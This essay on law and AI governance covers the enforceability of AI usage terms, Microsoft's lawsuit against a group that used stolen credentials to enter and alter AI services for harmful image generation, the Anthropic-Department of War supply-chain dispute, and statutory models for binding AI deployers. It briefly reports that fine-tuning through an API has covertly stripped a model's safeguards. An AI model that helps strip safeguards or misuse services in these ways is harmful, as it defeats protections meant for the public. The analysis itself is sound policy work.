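The developer might also have a claim against the utility that doesn't depend on a contract between them. In many American states, someone who knowingly persuades a company to break a contract can be liable to the other party. If the utility knew about the pump clause and demanded the timer anyway, the developer could try this claim. The claim would be much weaker against the engineers with the script, because they didn't persuade the software company to do anything.

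### Would the terms hold up?

The software company's first defense might be that it never agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley describe how American courts approach this question. In 2025, a federal appeals court distinguished terms merely posted on a website, which don't bind visitors, from terms a user must click to accept, which do. It placed a notice beside the sign-in button between the two. Anthropic's terms take effect when a customer first consents to them or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. In court, Anthropic would do better to rely on a recorded click than on use alone.

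The company might also argue that the engineer who clicked to accept the terms lacked the authority to sign contracts for it, an authority Anthropic's terms require. That argument gets weaker with every invoice the company pays. A developer can avoid it by having a company officer sign the pump clause.

Henderson and Lemley's deeper objection is that AI developers may own very little of what they supply. An ordinary software license relies heavily on copyright. The user needs permission to copy the program and loses it by breaking the license's conditions, so the owner can sue for infringement. But an automated process sets a model's weights, and no human writes its output, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that American copyright protects either. That leaves the developer with a contract claim, which may also fail because federal copyright law can preempt, or override, state-law claims that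 would give a company the equivalent of a copyright, even over material that copyright doesn't protect.

Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract that restricts copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a software license because it didn't consider a contract between two parties equivalent to a copyright. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in 2022, rejecting the lyrics site Genius's claim that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a judge in California rejected claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which had collected public posts from the site. The judge thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system.

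The pump clause requires a trained person and a pressure limit at the waterworks, so it has almost nothing to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to fare worst in court and think that highly specific safety terms may survive. Some courts are also less likely to find a claim preempted if the customer has promised to pay, as API customers do. The judge in the X case distinguished terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. A developer therefore has a good reason to negotiate the pump clause with the software company rather than just post it online.

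Copyright also matters less while the developer runs the model, because the developer can revoke access without a court's help, as Henderson and Lemley accept. Their objection is most serious for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer then has no access to revoke, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to any terms.

Newman and Sawicki treat the fine print as much more powerful. They point out that American courts treat online terms as contracts, and argue that even void terms can deter people from pursuing their rights. The two articles conflict less than they seem to, because an AI company can use a liability cap as a defense when somebody sues it, but has to start the case itself to enforce a safety rule in court.

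When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no AI developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of its terms, though some had suspended accounts. A developer that trains on other people's websites has a reason not to sue, because winning would strengthen the terms those websites could use against it. Henderson and Lemley also expect developers to enforce rules against competitors long before they enforce rules that protect the public. For the pump clause, this reluctance to sue seems a bigger problem than copyright law.

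Newman and Sawicki want legislatures to void some one-sided terms and to penalize companies that combine too many of them. A law like that should expressly preserve safety clauses, or the software company could use it to challenge the pump clause.

### Computer-misuse law and Microsoft's lawsuit

A developer might prefer a claim that doesn't depend on its terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. For years, many courts let website owners use it against visitors who had only broken the site's rules.

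The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Henderson and Lemley explain that, under the decision, people exceed their authorized access if they enter a part of the system that is closed to them, but not if they misuse a part that is open to them. The software company pays for its API key and uses the service that the key opens, so adding the timer breaks the contract but isn't hacking.

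Some scholars argue that the Act might cover a user who gets a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Henderson and Lemley think this stretches the law too far, because the user has only asked the question in a different way. They are equally doubtful that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works, would apply. The US Copyright Office also says that getting around a model's safeguards isn't circumvention under that law.

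The developer has a stronger case after it revokes the software company's key. If the company then logs in with someone else's password, it does so without permission, and Henderson and Lemley expect claims about bypassed logins to be more successful. The developer should therefore revoke access in writing before it sues, and keep proof that the company received the notice.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group that collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. The group altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for making harmful images such as sexual images of celebrities. The court issued a temporary restraining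 order and a preliminary injunction, which Microsoft used to seize a website important to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) makes claims under both of those federal laws, under trademark and racketeering law, and under Virginia law for trespass to Microsoft's property and interference with its contracts. It doesn't claim breach of contract, although Microsoft alleges that several defendants violated its terms of use. The complaint also covers three people who allegedly gained access unlawfully but don't appear to have made any forbidden content. Microsoft can accuse them of unlawful access without showing that they broke its content rules.

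The complaint also shows how an American company can try to bring foreign defendants before a local court. Microsoft relies partly on the group's use of ".org" and ".net" web addresses, which companies in Virginia manage. A court may be able to shut down a website even if its owner never appears, which is one reason an injunction against people abroad can be more useful than damages.

Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group and led some members to blame one another. Microsoft has an interest in presenting the lawsuit as a success, and the group may have been able to open another website. Still, a developer could take the same approach if a thief stole the software company's key and started sending commands to 40 waterworks. This approach would be little use against the software company itself, which used its own key.

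### What the regulator can add

If the developer does everything its approval requires and the software company keeps the timer, the regulator may have nobody to penalize, because it can't sue under a contract it didn't sign.

One solution is to give the regulator rights under the contracts. The approval condition could require the developer to add this paragraph to the pump clause:

> The regulator is an intended beneficiary of clauses 1 to 6 and may ask a court to order any party to perform them. No arbitration clause or limit on liability applies to such a request. The parties may not change or remove this right without the regulator's written consent.

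The second sentence is needed because a third party that enforces a contract may have to accept its arbitration clause, and a public regulator shouldn't have to argue about water safety before a private arbitrator in San Francisco. The right is useful mainly for getting injunctions, since the regulator usually has no financial loss to recover. A public body also has only the powers the law gives it, so the legislature may have to authorize the regulator to accept and use such a right. The software company could also defeat the arrangement by leaving the paragraph out of the utility's contract.

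A duty to suspend works faster and doesn't depend on the wording of the utility's contract. The condition could require the developer to stop the agent's commands within 24 hours of an order from the regulator. The order should identify the affected waterworks and allow a longer period for any that can't yet run its pumps by hand. It should also state how the software company can get the commands restored. The law should specify who pays for losses caused by a regulator's mistake, because the developer's terms will probably make the customer bear them.

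The duty to suspend service should apply only to breaches that are dangerous or that the software company has refused to correct. A company that expected to lose its service for reporting a single skipped confirmation would stop reporting.

Mandatory breach reports can conflict with the developer's duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's terms treat a customer's inputs and outputs as confidential but allow disclosure when a law, a court or an administrative order requires it. A voluntary report that quotes the agent's commands could therefore break the contract. The software company might also argue that an approval condition isn't a law, so the regulator should impose the reporting duty by formal order or require developers to add an express exception to their contracts.

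Anthropic's terms also require it to tell the customer promptly about a compelled disclosure, unless expressly prohibited from doing so, and to cooperate with the customer's efforts to narrow it. A regulator that plans a surprise inspection should therefore expressly prohibit the notice. Once OpenAI has suspended or terminated a customer, its agreement lets it share information related to abusive content if this is reasonably necessary to protect others from harm. Before then, it can generally disclose confidential information only when the law requires it.

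None of this stops the software company from taking the agent and its timer to another developer. Developers could respond by sharing a list of banned customers, but competition law makes that risky. Henderson and Lemley note that companies generally have wide freedom to choose whom they deal with. But an agreement among competitors to refuse the same customer can amount to an illegal boycott. The risk grows if developers list companies for commercial reasons. For example, Anthropic bans customers from building competing products, so a shared list of everyone who had broken a developer's terms could shut a new competitor out of the market.

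A shared list would also spread mistakes. In the earlier example of one million accounts, human reviewers still suspended about 500 innocent customers. Each of them could have gone to another developer, but with a shared list, one developer's mistake could cut them off from every leading model.

The regulator should therefore keep the list itself. It would list a company only for a serious safety breach, after hearing the company's side, and would remove it once the company had corrected the breach. Developers would send the regulator evidence of breaches but no information about prices or sales. Each approval could then forbid the holder to supply a listed company for use in waterworks, but still allow the holder to sell that company a model for writing invoices. Because developers would be following a public rule, they would not need to agree with one another about whom to refuse, which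 should greatly reduce the competition-law risk.

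## When a government customer refuses the restrictions

The developer can cut off the software company because it can do without that customer. A government department is harder to lose. It spends heavily, can buy from a competitor, and has legal powers over its suppliers that ordinary customers don't have. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used such powers against Anthropic after the company refused to drop two restrictions.

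### The terms before the dispute

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. Some clause like this is hard to avoid, because an intelligence agency may lawfully do things that the ordinary policy forbids, but it leaves Anthropic as the only judge of what is adequate.

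The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms under which the department's staff used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. By January 2026, the policy those companies had accepted allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software finds a target, decides it meets the criteria for attack and launches the strike.

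The two prohibitions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It couldn't see the department's prompts or block a forbidden use. For a long time the department didn't seem to mind the prohibitions. In July 2025, with both in place, it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted a term that let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

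On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a repost of the court's March opinion. Under this rule, officials should not accept usage restrictions that go beyond the law. After the instruction, a concession to Anthropic would have needed an exception to the department's policy.

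Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on the 27th. If Anthropic still refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. Amodei had already offered to help the department move to another supplier, and he publicly refused its demands on the 26th.

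On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received two formal letters, each under a different statute. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

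### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because one of the statutes requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in California.

On 26 March Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the letters. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) left the department free to stop using Claude and to choose another supplier by lawful means. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and found it entitled to a permanent injunction. The government won on a claim about the limits of presidential power, and some agencies won because they had taken no final action against the company.

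The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the second letter. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, the court upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain by two votes to one.

| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What did Anthropic challenge? | The government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
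| Who must pose the risk, under the statute? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the exclusion afterwards |

The difference between the statutes probably explains part of the split. Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, which doesn't describe a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Section 4713 also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The government didn't defend the boycott and conceded that no statute authorized it.

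The judges also saw the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and on a dispute about whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. The district court gave both less weight. It found that Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking with one of the department's software vendors, questioned the use of Claude in it. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

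By August the government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version.

The appeals ruling should worry anyone drafting safety conditions, because trained refusals are one of the few controls a developer can apply without the customer's help. If these refusals can support a finding of supply-chain risk, a developer could lose government work for building in a limit that its approval required. The majority held only that the department had enough support for its conclusion about Claude, not that every refusal is such a risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in the case, criticizes the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain.

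Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a firm forecast. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision.

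For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling blocks a government-wide ban. MeriTalk described much the same division in April, after the courts' first orders. Neither court decided whether a supplier should be able to limit lawful military use, and Lin's March opinion expressly declined to do so.

### The department's argument

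Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a budget or change the law, but they have no such control over a software supplier. If the makers of engines, maps and radios all added ethical limits, a commander might have to clear an operation with a dozen companies, any of which could change its policy under new management. "Lawful" is also a real limit, which courts, inspectors and military lawyers apply.

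The practical objection is that even a reasonable restriction can have unclear limits, and soldiers bear the risk if someone argues about them at the wrong moment. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic presumably meant the offer of exceptions as flexibility, but having to call a supplier looks much like a veto to an officer with minutes to act.

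### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic argued that it knew where Claude fails. It didn't think Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A manufacturer that believes its product will fail in a particular use would normally be blamed for selling it for that use. Anthropic had given up most other restrictions, had never tried to block a particular operation, and offered to leave quietly.

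It also argued that "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard where the law is out of date. Surveillance law developed when watching millions of people required a large staff, and a model removes much of that need. The executive branch also makes the first judgment about what is lawful, often in secret.

The argument from reliability is the stronger of the two, at least when a company makes it. It rests on knowledge that the developer has and the customer may lack, and new test results could settle it. The department also runs its own tests before it uses a model, so it doesn't rely entirely on the developer's opinion. The argument about surveillance law may well be right, but it is a political judgment, and Anthropic has no better claim to make it for the country than any other company. Congress could settle it with a statute. Until then, the supplier's refusal to sell is modest resistance,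 because the department can still buy from another supplier.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of its break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater", but he was an angry competitor, so his account is weak evidence of what the contract says. Hegseth's January memo is better evidence of what the department asks for. A developer that accepts those terms can keep its own limits only outside the usage clause, for example in the model's training, and the D.C. Circuit has made that riskier.

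Government buyers accept some restrictions. US agencies that buy OpenAI's services through the reseller Carahsoft agree not to let their users break OpenAI's policies. An agency that wants the services for paperwork gives up little by promising not to use them to build weapons.

### Terms that leave operations to the customer

Better drafting could have dealt with the department's practical objection, though not its objection in principle. A defense contract might include these terms:

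> 1. The customer will not use the model to select and attack a target without a decision by an accountable person.
> 2. During an operation, the customer alone decides whether a use complies with clause 1. The supplier may not interrupt or alter the service because it disagrees.
> 3. The customer will record every use that its own staff or the supplier has questioned. An inspector with the necessary security clearance will review the records every six months and report any breach to the legislature.
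> 4. Either side may end the contract on 180 days' notice, and the supplier will help the customer move to another model.

Under clause 2, the developer gives up the power to stop a breach in progress, but Anthropic never had that power on the department's systems. Clause 3 replaces a developer's usual monitoring with inspection, because no military will send its classified prompts to a supplier. The inspector may work for the government being inspected. The 180 days match the time the department gave its own staff to remove Claude.

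The department would probably still have refused, because clause 1 forbids something that may be lawful. But the dispute would then have been about whether a person must make the decision to attack, and nobody could have claimed that Anthropic wanted a role in military command.

### If the restriction were an approval condition

Suppose that every frontier model needed approval, and that every approval forbade the holder to supply its model for attacks made without a human decision. Anthropic could then refuse the department without losing the contract to another approved developer, which would have to insist on the same restriction. The department would also have little reason to threaten Anthropic, which would have no legal power to give way. Because the rule would come from a public body, it would also address much of the department's complaint about private vetoes.

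The state can avoid the restrictions in ways that a waterworks can't. The simplest is to exempt itself. The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and an American licensing law would very likely do something similar. The department could also train a model itself or use one whose weights anyone can download. Or it could keep using a copy it already has, because a condition on future supply wouldn't affect that copy, and the district court found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems.

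Putting the regulator inside the executive branch creates a further danger. The three main proposals in Congress would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which answers to the same president who ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. That president could have the condition waived. Worse, the regulator could hold up approval of a developer's next model until the developer dropped its own restrictions. A developer that loses the Pentagon loses one large customer and some of that customer's contractors, but without approval it can't sell the model to anyone. A licensing law that ignored this risk would have given the government far more leverage over developers than it used in February.

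The statute could include a paragraph like this:

> The regulator may not refuse, delay or restrict an approval because the holder has declined to supply a model for a particular use. A public body may depart from an approval condition only under a written exemption that names the condition, the use and an end date no more than 12 months away. The regulator will send each exemption to the responsible committee of the legislature within seven days. An order compelling the holder to supply a model does not itself create an exemption.

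The last sentence deals with the Defense Production Act threat. Without it, a developer could be ordered to supply the model while a condition forbids it to, and would have to guess which one a court would enforce. The 12-month limit is a weak check because an agency can renew an exemption every year, and eventually nobody may read the renewals. The committee would also need access to secret exemptions. Still, getting an official to sign and justify an exemption is harder than quietly leaving a clause out of a contract.

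### Other customers that are hard to refuse

A company that refuses a powerful customer can lose much more than the value of the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company estimated that the full set of measures, including the boycott, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least 20 times as much. Anthropic was seeking an injunction, so it had a reason to estimate high, but other evidence also suggests losses beyond the contract. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

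The fear also extends to uses that the legal ban doesn't cover. At a hearing in the California case, the government's lawyer accepted that contractors could use Claude in work unrelated to the department. But after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a contractor with one small Claude subscription and a large defense contract, dropping the subscription is cheaper than proving that it never uses Claude in its defense work.

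Few private customers could frighten other companies like that, but many could demand looser terms. Suppose one national company runs 60 percent of a country's waterworks and will buy the pump agent only if the confirmation step is removed. The software company would lose 60 percent of its market by refusing, so it asks the developer to waive the step for this customer. If the pump clause is only the developer's own policy, the developer may well decide that such a large, experienced operator already has adequate procedures. The protection would then be weakest at the large operator, where a mistake could flood the most streets, while the village waterworks would keep the strict terms because it has no bargaining power.

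Requiring the regulator's consent before a developer weakens the pump clause, even for a single customer, would prevent this. The consent should be public and apply to a type of system rather than a named company, so that if the national operator proves that another safeguard works as well as confirmation, the village can use it too. The developer should also have to report every request for looser terms, including those it refuses. The regulator can learn from a refused request which customer may soon look for another supplier, and which rule that customer most wants to avoid.

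## Choosing between contracts and duties set by law

A law that directly binds every waterworks removes the bargaining advantage a national water company has over a village. But inspecting every company is expensive, so legislatures should reserve direct duties for cases where contracts are likely to fail.

### Five questions to ask

1. How bad is the worst likely harm, and who suffers it? If it is small, or affects only the company that signed, a contract is enough.
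2. Can the developer see the dangerous use and stop it in time? If it can't, the law should bind the company that can.
3. Does the developer gain by looking away? If it does, the law should not rely on the developer alone.
4. How many companies would the duty cover? A regulator can license 50 companies one at a time, but 50,000 need a general rule.
5. Can a regulator find those companies and penalize them? If it can't, the duty must also bind a seller, platform or developer within its reach.

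A contract is enough for a retailer's chatbot that might recommend the wrong shoes, but the agent that runs the pumps should also be covered by duties set by law. The residents whose basements would flood are not parties to the contract, and the developer can't see what happens in the control room.

The more severe the possible harm, the less failure is tolerable. In the earlier example of three handovers, the confirmation rule worked at 58 utilities in 100. That rate might be acceptable for a rule about labeling AI-written advertisements, but it is far too low for protecting a town's water, and even 99 in 100 could be too low for work on dangerous viruses. When one failure could kill thousands of people, the law should bind the customer even if the developer can see everything the customer does and has no reason to ignore violations.

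The easiest way to judge the developer's incentive is to compare what it would lose by acting and by waiting. If an account brings in $30,000 a year and an investigation costs $5,000, a developer that investigates may lose $35,000. If it doesn't investigate, somebody else will probably pay for the flood damage.

The number of companies matters because inspectors are scarce. A regulator with ten inspectors who can each visit 50 sites a year could visit each of 2,000 waterworks once every four years on average. If a utility saves $150,000 a year by leaving its control room empty at night, it saves $600,000 between visits, so a smaller fine wouldn't deter it. The same inspectors would need 200 years to visit 100,000 chatbot companies, so the law has to rely on other people, such as users who can sue, to find those companies' breaches.

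### How contractors became liable under US health privacy law

American health privacy law once relied on contracts for part of the supply chain, but Congress decided that this wasn't enough. The rules, known as HIPAA after a 1996 act, cover hospitals and insurers, which often hand patient data to contractors ("business associates") such as billing companies. According to HIPAA Guide's *HHS Confirms When Business Associates Can be Held Directly Liable*, these contractors originally had only a contractual duty to follow the rules, and the government couldn't hold them directly liable for violations.

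In the HITECH Act of 2009, Congress made hospitals' contractors directly liable for certain HIPAA requirements, and the health department set out the details in a 2013 rule, according to HHS's *Direct Liability of Business Associates*. The purpose was to make contractors more accountable for how they use, disclose and protect patient data, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final HIPAA Rules Clarifies Direct Liability of Business Associates and Subcontractors* (2013). The rule also binds subcontractors, so the government can act against a company two contracts away from the hospital.

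The law firm Jones Day (2019) points out that under the 2013 rule, a company can be a business associate without having signed an agreement. A drafter should copy this feature so that duties still apply when a contract lacks a flow-down clause. In the pump example, 27 utilities in 100 never received the confirmation rule. A statute that applied to anyone who lets an AI agent control a public water supply would still bind those utilities.

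The contracts still have a purpose because only some HIPAA duties apply to contractors directly, and the hospital needs an agreement about matters such as what the contractor may do with the data. A pump law could similarly cover confirmation, pressure limits and incident reports, and leave notice of model updates to the contract.

Enforcement came slowly. The department didn't publish its fact sheet listing ten grounds for contractors' direct liability until 24 May 2019, ten years after the act. A day earlier, it had announced that a contractor would pay $100,000 and carry out a corrective plan, according to JD Supra. The settlement shows that the government can now penalize a contractor without going through the hospital. It is weak evidence that patients' data became safer, and a large contractor could treat $100,000 as a business expense. A legislature that makes the same change for AI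 should list the duties in the statute, so that companies don't have to wait years to learn what they are.

The case for direct duties is probably stronger for AI than for hospitals' contractors. A hospital has good reasons to enforce its contracts because it chooses its contractors and owes its patients privacy itself. A model's developer may not know that the utility exists, so it may have less reason to enforce terms that protect it.

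### A general license that needs no application

Direct liability doesn't require thousands of license applications. Many American factories use gauges that contain a little radioactive material, for example to measure how full a tank is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *General License Uses of Nuclear Materials* describes how a general license covers the users of these gauges. The maker needs a specific license to distribute the gauge, and gets it only if a regulator finds the safety features and instructions adequate. Anyone who then acquires the gauge automatically holds a general license, without applying, and has to follow its conditions.

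These conditions include following the instructions, keeping the labels in place, disposing of the device properly and reporting damage. They work much like a binding pesticide label, except that the user also becomes a licensee whom the regulator can inspect.

The scheme dates from 1959, and by 2000 its weaknesses were clear. About 40,000 users were authorized to hold some 600,000 devices, according to the Commission's final rule in the Federal Register (2000). The Commission hadn't regularly contacted or inspected these users because the risk from each device was small. Some users didn't know about their duties. A few devices ended up in scrap metal and melted in steel mills, contaminating the mills, the steel and the waste. Known radiation exposures had generally stayed within the public limits, but the Commission thought significant exposures were possible.

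The Commission kept the general license and added annual registration for the riskier devices, which it expected to affect about 4,300 users. Distributors already reported their transfers every quarter, so the Commission could send each user a form with the details filled in, as many states do for car registrations. Every general licensee, registered or not, also had to appoint a person responsible for knowing the rules. The Commission expected the fee to be $440 to $450 per registration, a modest total of about $1.9 million a year for all 4,300 users.

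Unused devices have a separate rule because people forget them. With some exceptions, users may not keep one in storage for more than two years. People can forget unused software too. A utility may stop using a pump agent but leave its access to the valves switched on, and an attacker could find that connection years later.

A general license for the pump agent might read:

> (1) Anyone who runs a public water supply may use a pump agent approved by the regulator without applying for permission, but must follow the conditions in the schedule from the agent's first command. (2) The operator must appoint a person who knows those conditions and has the authority to switch the agent off. (3) Every three months, each seller must tell the regulator which waterworks have received the agent and which model it runs on. (4) An operator that has not used the agent for 60 days must remove the agent's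 access to pumps and valves.

The schedule would contain the confirmation rule and the pressure limits. Clause 3 lets the regulator find the utilities and remind them of their duties, so a missing contract term no longer matters.

But a sealed gauge is much easier to approve than an agent, because its shielding protects even a user with no radiation training and it stays the same for years. The software company can change the agent's instructions every week. The regulator should therefore approve the agent together with the separate equipment that holds back dangerous commands, and require a new approval when either that equipment or the agent's permissions change.

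### China's lighter registration for products that call a filed model

China uses two levels of permission for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A company that develops, fine-tunes or runs its own model must complete a national filing. A company that directly uses a model someone else has filed needs only a lighter registration, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. According to Digital Policy Alert, the internet regulator's local offices register applications that call a filed model through an API, and live products must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

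At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing and 435 applications had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* reports that the totals had reached 988 and 598 by 30 June 2026. Fewer applications had registered than services had filed, even though hundreds of products can call the same model. This may be because many Chinese companies fine-tune or host their own models, or because some that should register don't. The totals are consistent with either explanation, so they are weak evidence of how well the lighter level works.

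The public display is worth copying because a utility that knows its agent's model can look up that model's conditions, and a regulator that finds a fault in a model can search the register for products that use it. But a scheme concerned with public opinion would probably miss an agent that controls pumps and is used only by a waterworks. A safety register would have to define its scope by what products can do.

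China's line between local registration and national filing is also much stricter than the EU's test for becoming a model provider. The software company's fine-tune on pump manuals was far too small to make it a model provider in the EU, but in China, if the service were covered, the same fine-tune would move it from local registration to national filing. The Chinese rule is simple to apply, but it gives companies a reason to avoid even fine-tunes that make a product safer.

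### Should the law bind companies that modify models?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) makes the most careful case for starting with the original developer. It covers companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify another company's model, including by building a program around it. The software company in the pump example is one of these, but the utility isn't, because it uses the agent as sold.

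Rules for the original developer leave a gap when other companies build on its model, because a modification can remove the safeguards on which an approval depended. Researchers did this covertly to GPT-4 by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's API. It can also happen by accident, since training on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals.

Other modifications make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on techniques that improve a model after its main training. Most of the techniques studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. The regulator may therefore have approved a much weaker model than the one a customer uses. A developer could exploit this gap itself by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that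 the parent company is not allowed to use.

One argument against directly regulating companies that build on frontier models is that there are so many of them. During 2023, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from more than 1,000 organizations to more than 18,000. Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, which may leave the market, or ignore the law if they think nobody will check. If thousands of companies had to prove that their systems were safe, there might not be enough experts to write the proofs or officials to read them.

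A company that uses the model only through an API may also be unable to tell whether it has damaged a safeguard, let alone repair it. The original developer is better placed to monitor fine-tuning, vet customers and limit what they may change. But a law that binds only the developer leaves the regulator unable to act against a reckless customer. It may also lead developers to ban useful modifications or store everyone's conversations for long periods. Many of the developer's controls are also impractical for models whose weights are public.

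Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should issue voluntary guidance, require any developers they regulate to account for likely modifications to their models, and watch for harm before imposing duties on the companies that modify them. Those duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the company either knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or had another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. The company would then have to register and show either that its changes don't create such a risk or that it has dealt with the risk.

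Most small companies would never meet the narrow test, so much of the objection about them doesn't apply. Limited control is a reason to choose the duties carefully, but it doesn't justify having none. The software company can't repair the model's weights, but it wrote the agent's code and can be held responsible for the pause built into that code.

Waiting for evidence of harm is the weakest part of the proposal. Williams and colleagues find verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" and suggest that the causal link may be hard to prove. Waiting won't make it easier to prove, so governments may never get the evidence they want, even if harm occurs. The approach makes sense for faults that happen often and do little damage, but much less sense for a modification that could help someone produce a pathogen, where the first clear example might be a disaster.

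The test also misses some dangerous conduct. The software company's 60-second timer doesn't change the model's safeguards, so only the broad wording about unacceptable risk might cover it. The utility engineers who wrote a script to click "confirm" didn't modify a model. Rules about modification therefore need to be paired with rules about use.

Industry groups raised similar objections to a California chatbot bill in 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, the American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. TechNet, a trade group, complained that it overlapped with a law California had passed the year before. The overlap is easier to fix than the costs, and the final text addressed part of it.

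### California's duties for chatbot operators

California law binds the company that offers a companion chatbot to the public, regardless of who trained the model. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A company is an operator under the law if it makes a platform for such chatbots available to a user in the state. The law exempts bots used only for customer service, as well as some voice assistants and video game characters.

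Most of the law's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. It may not let the chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

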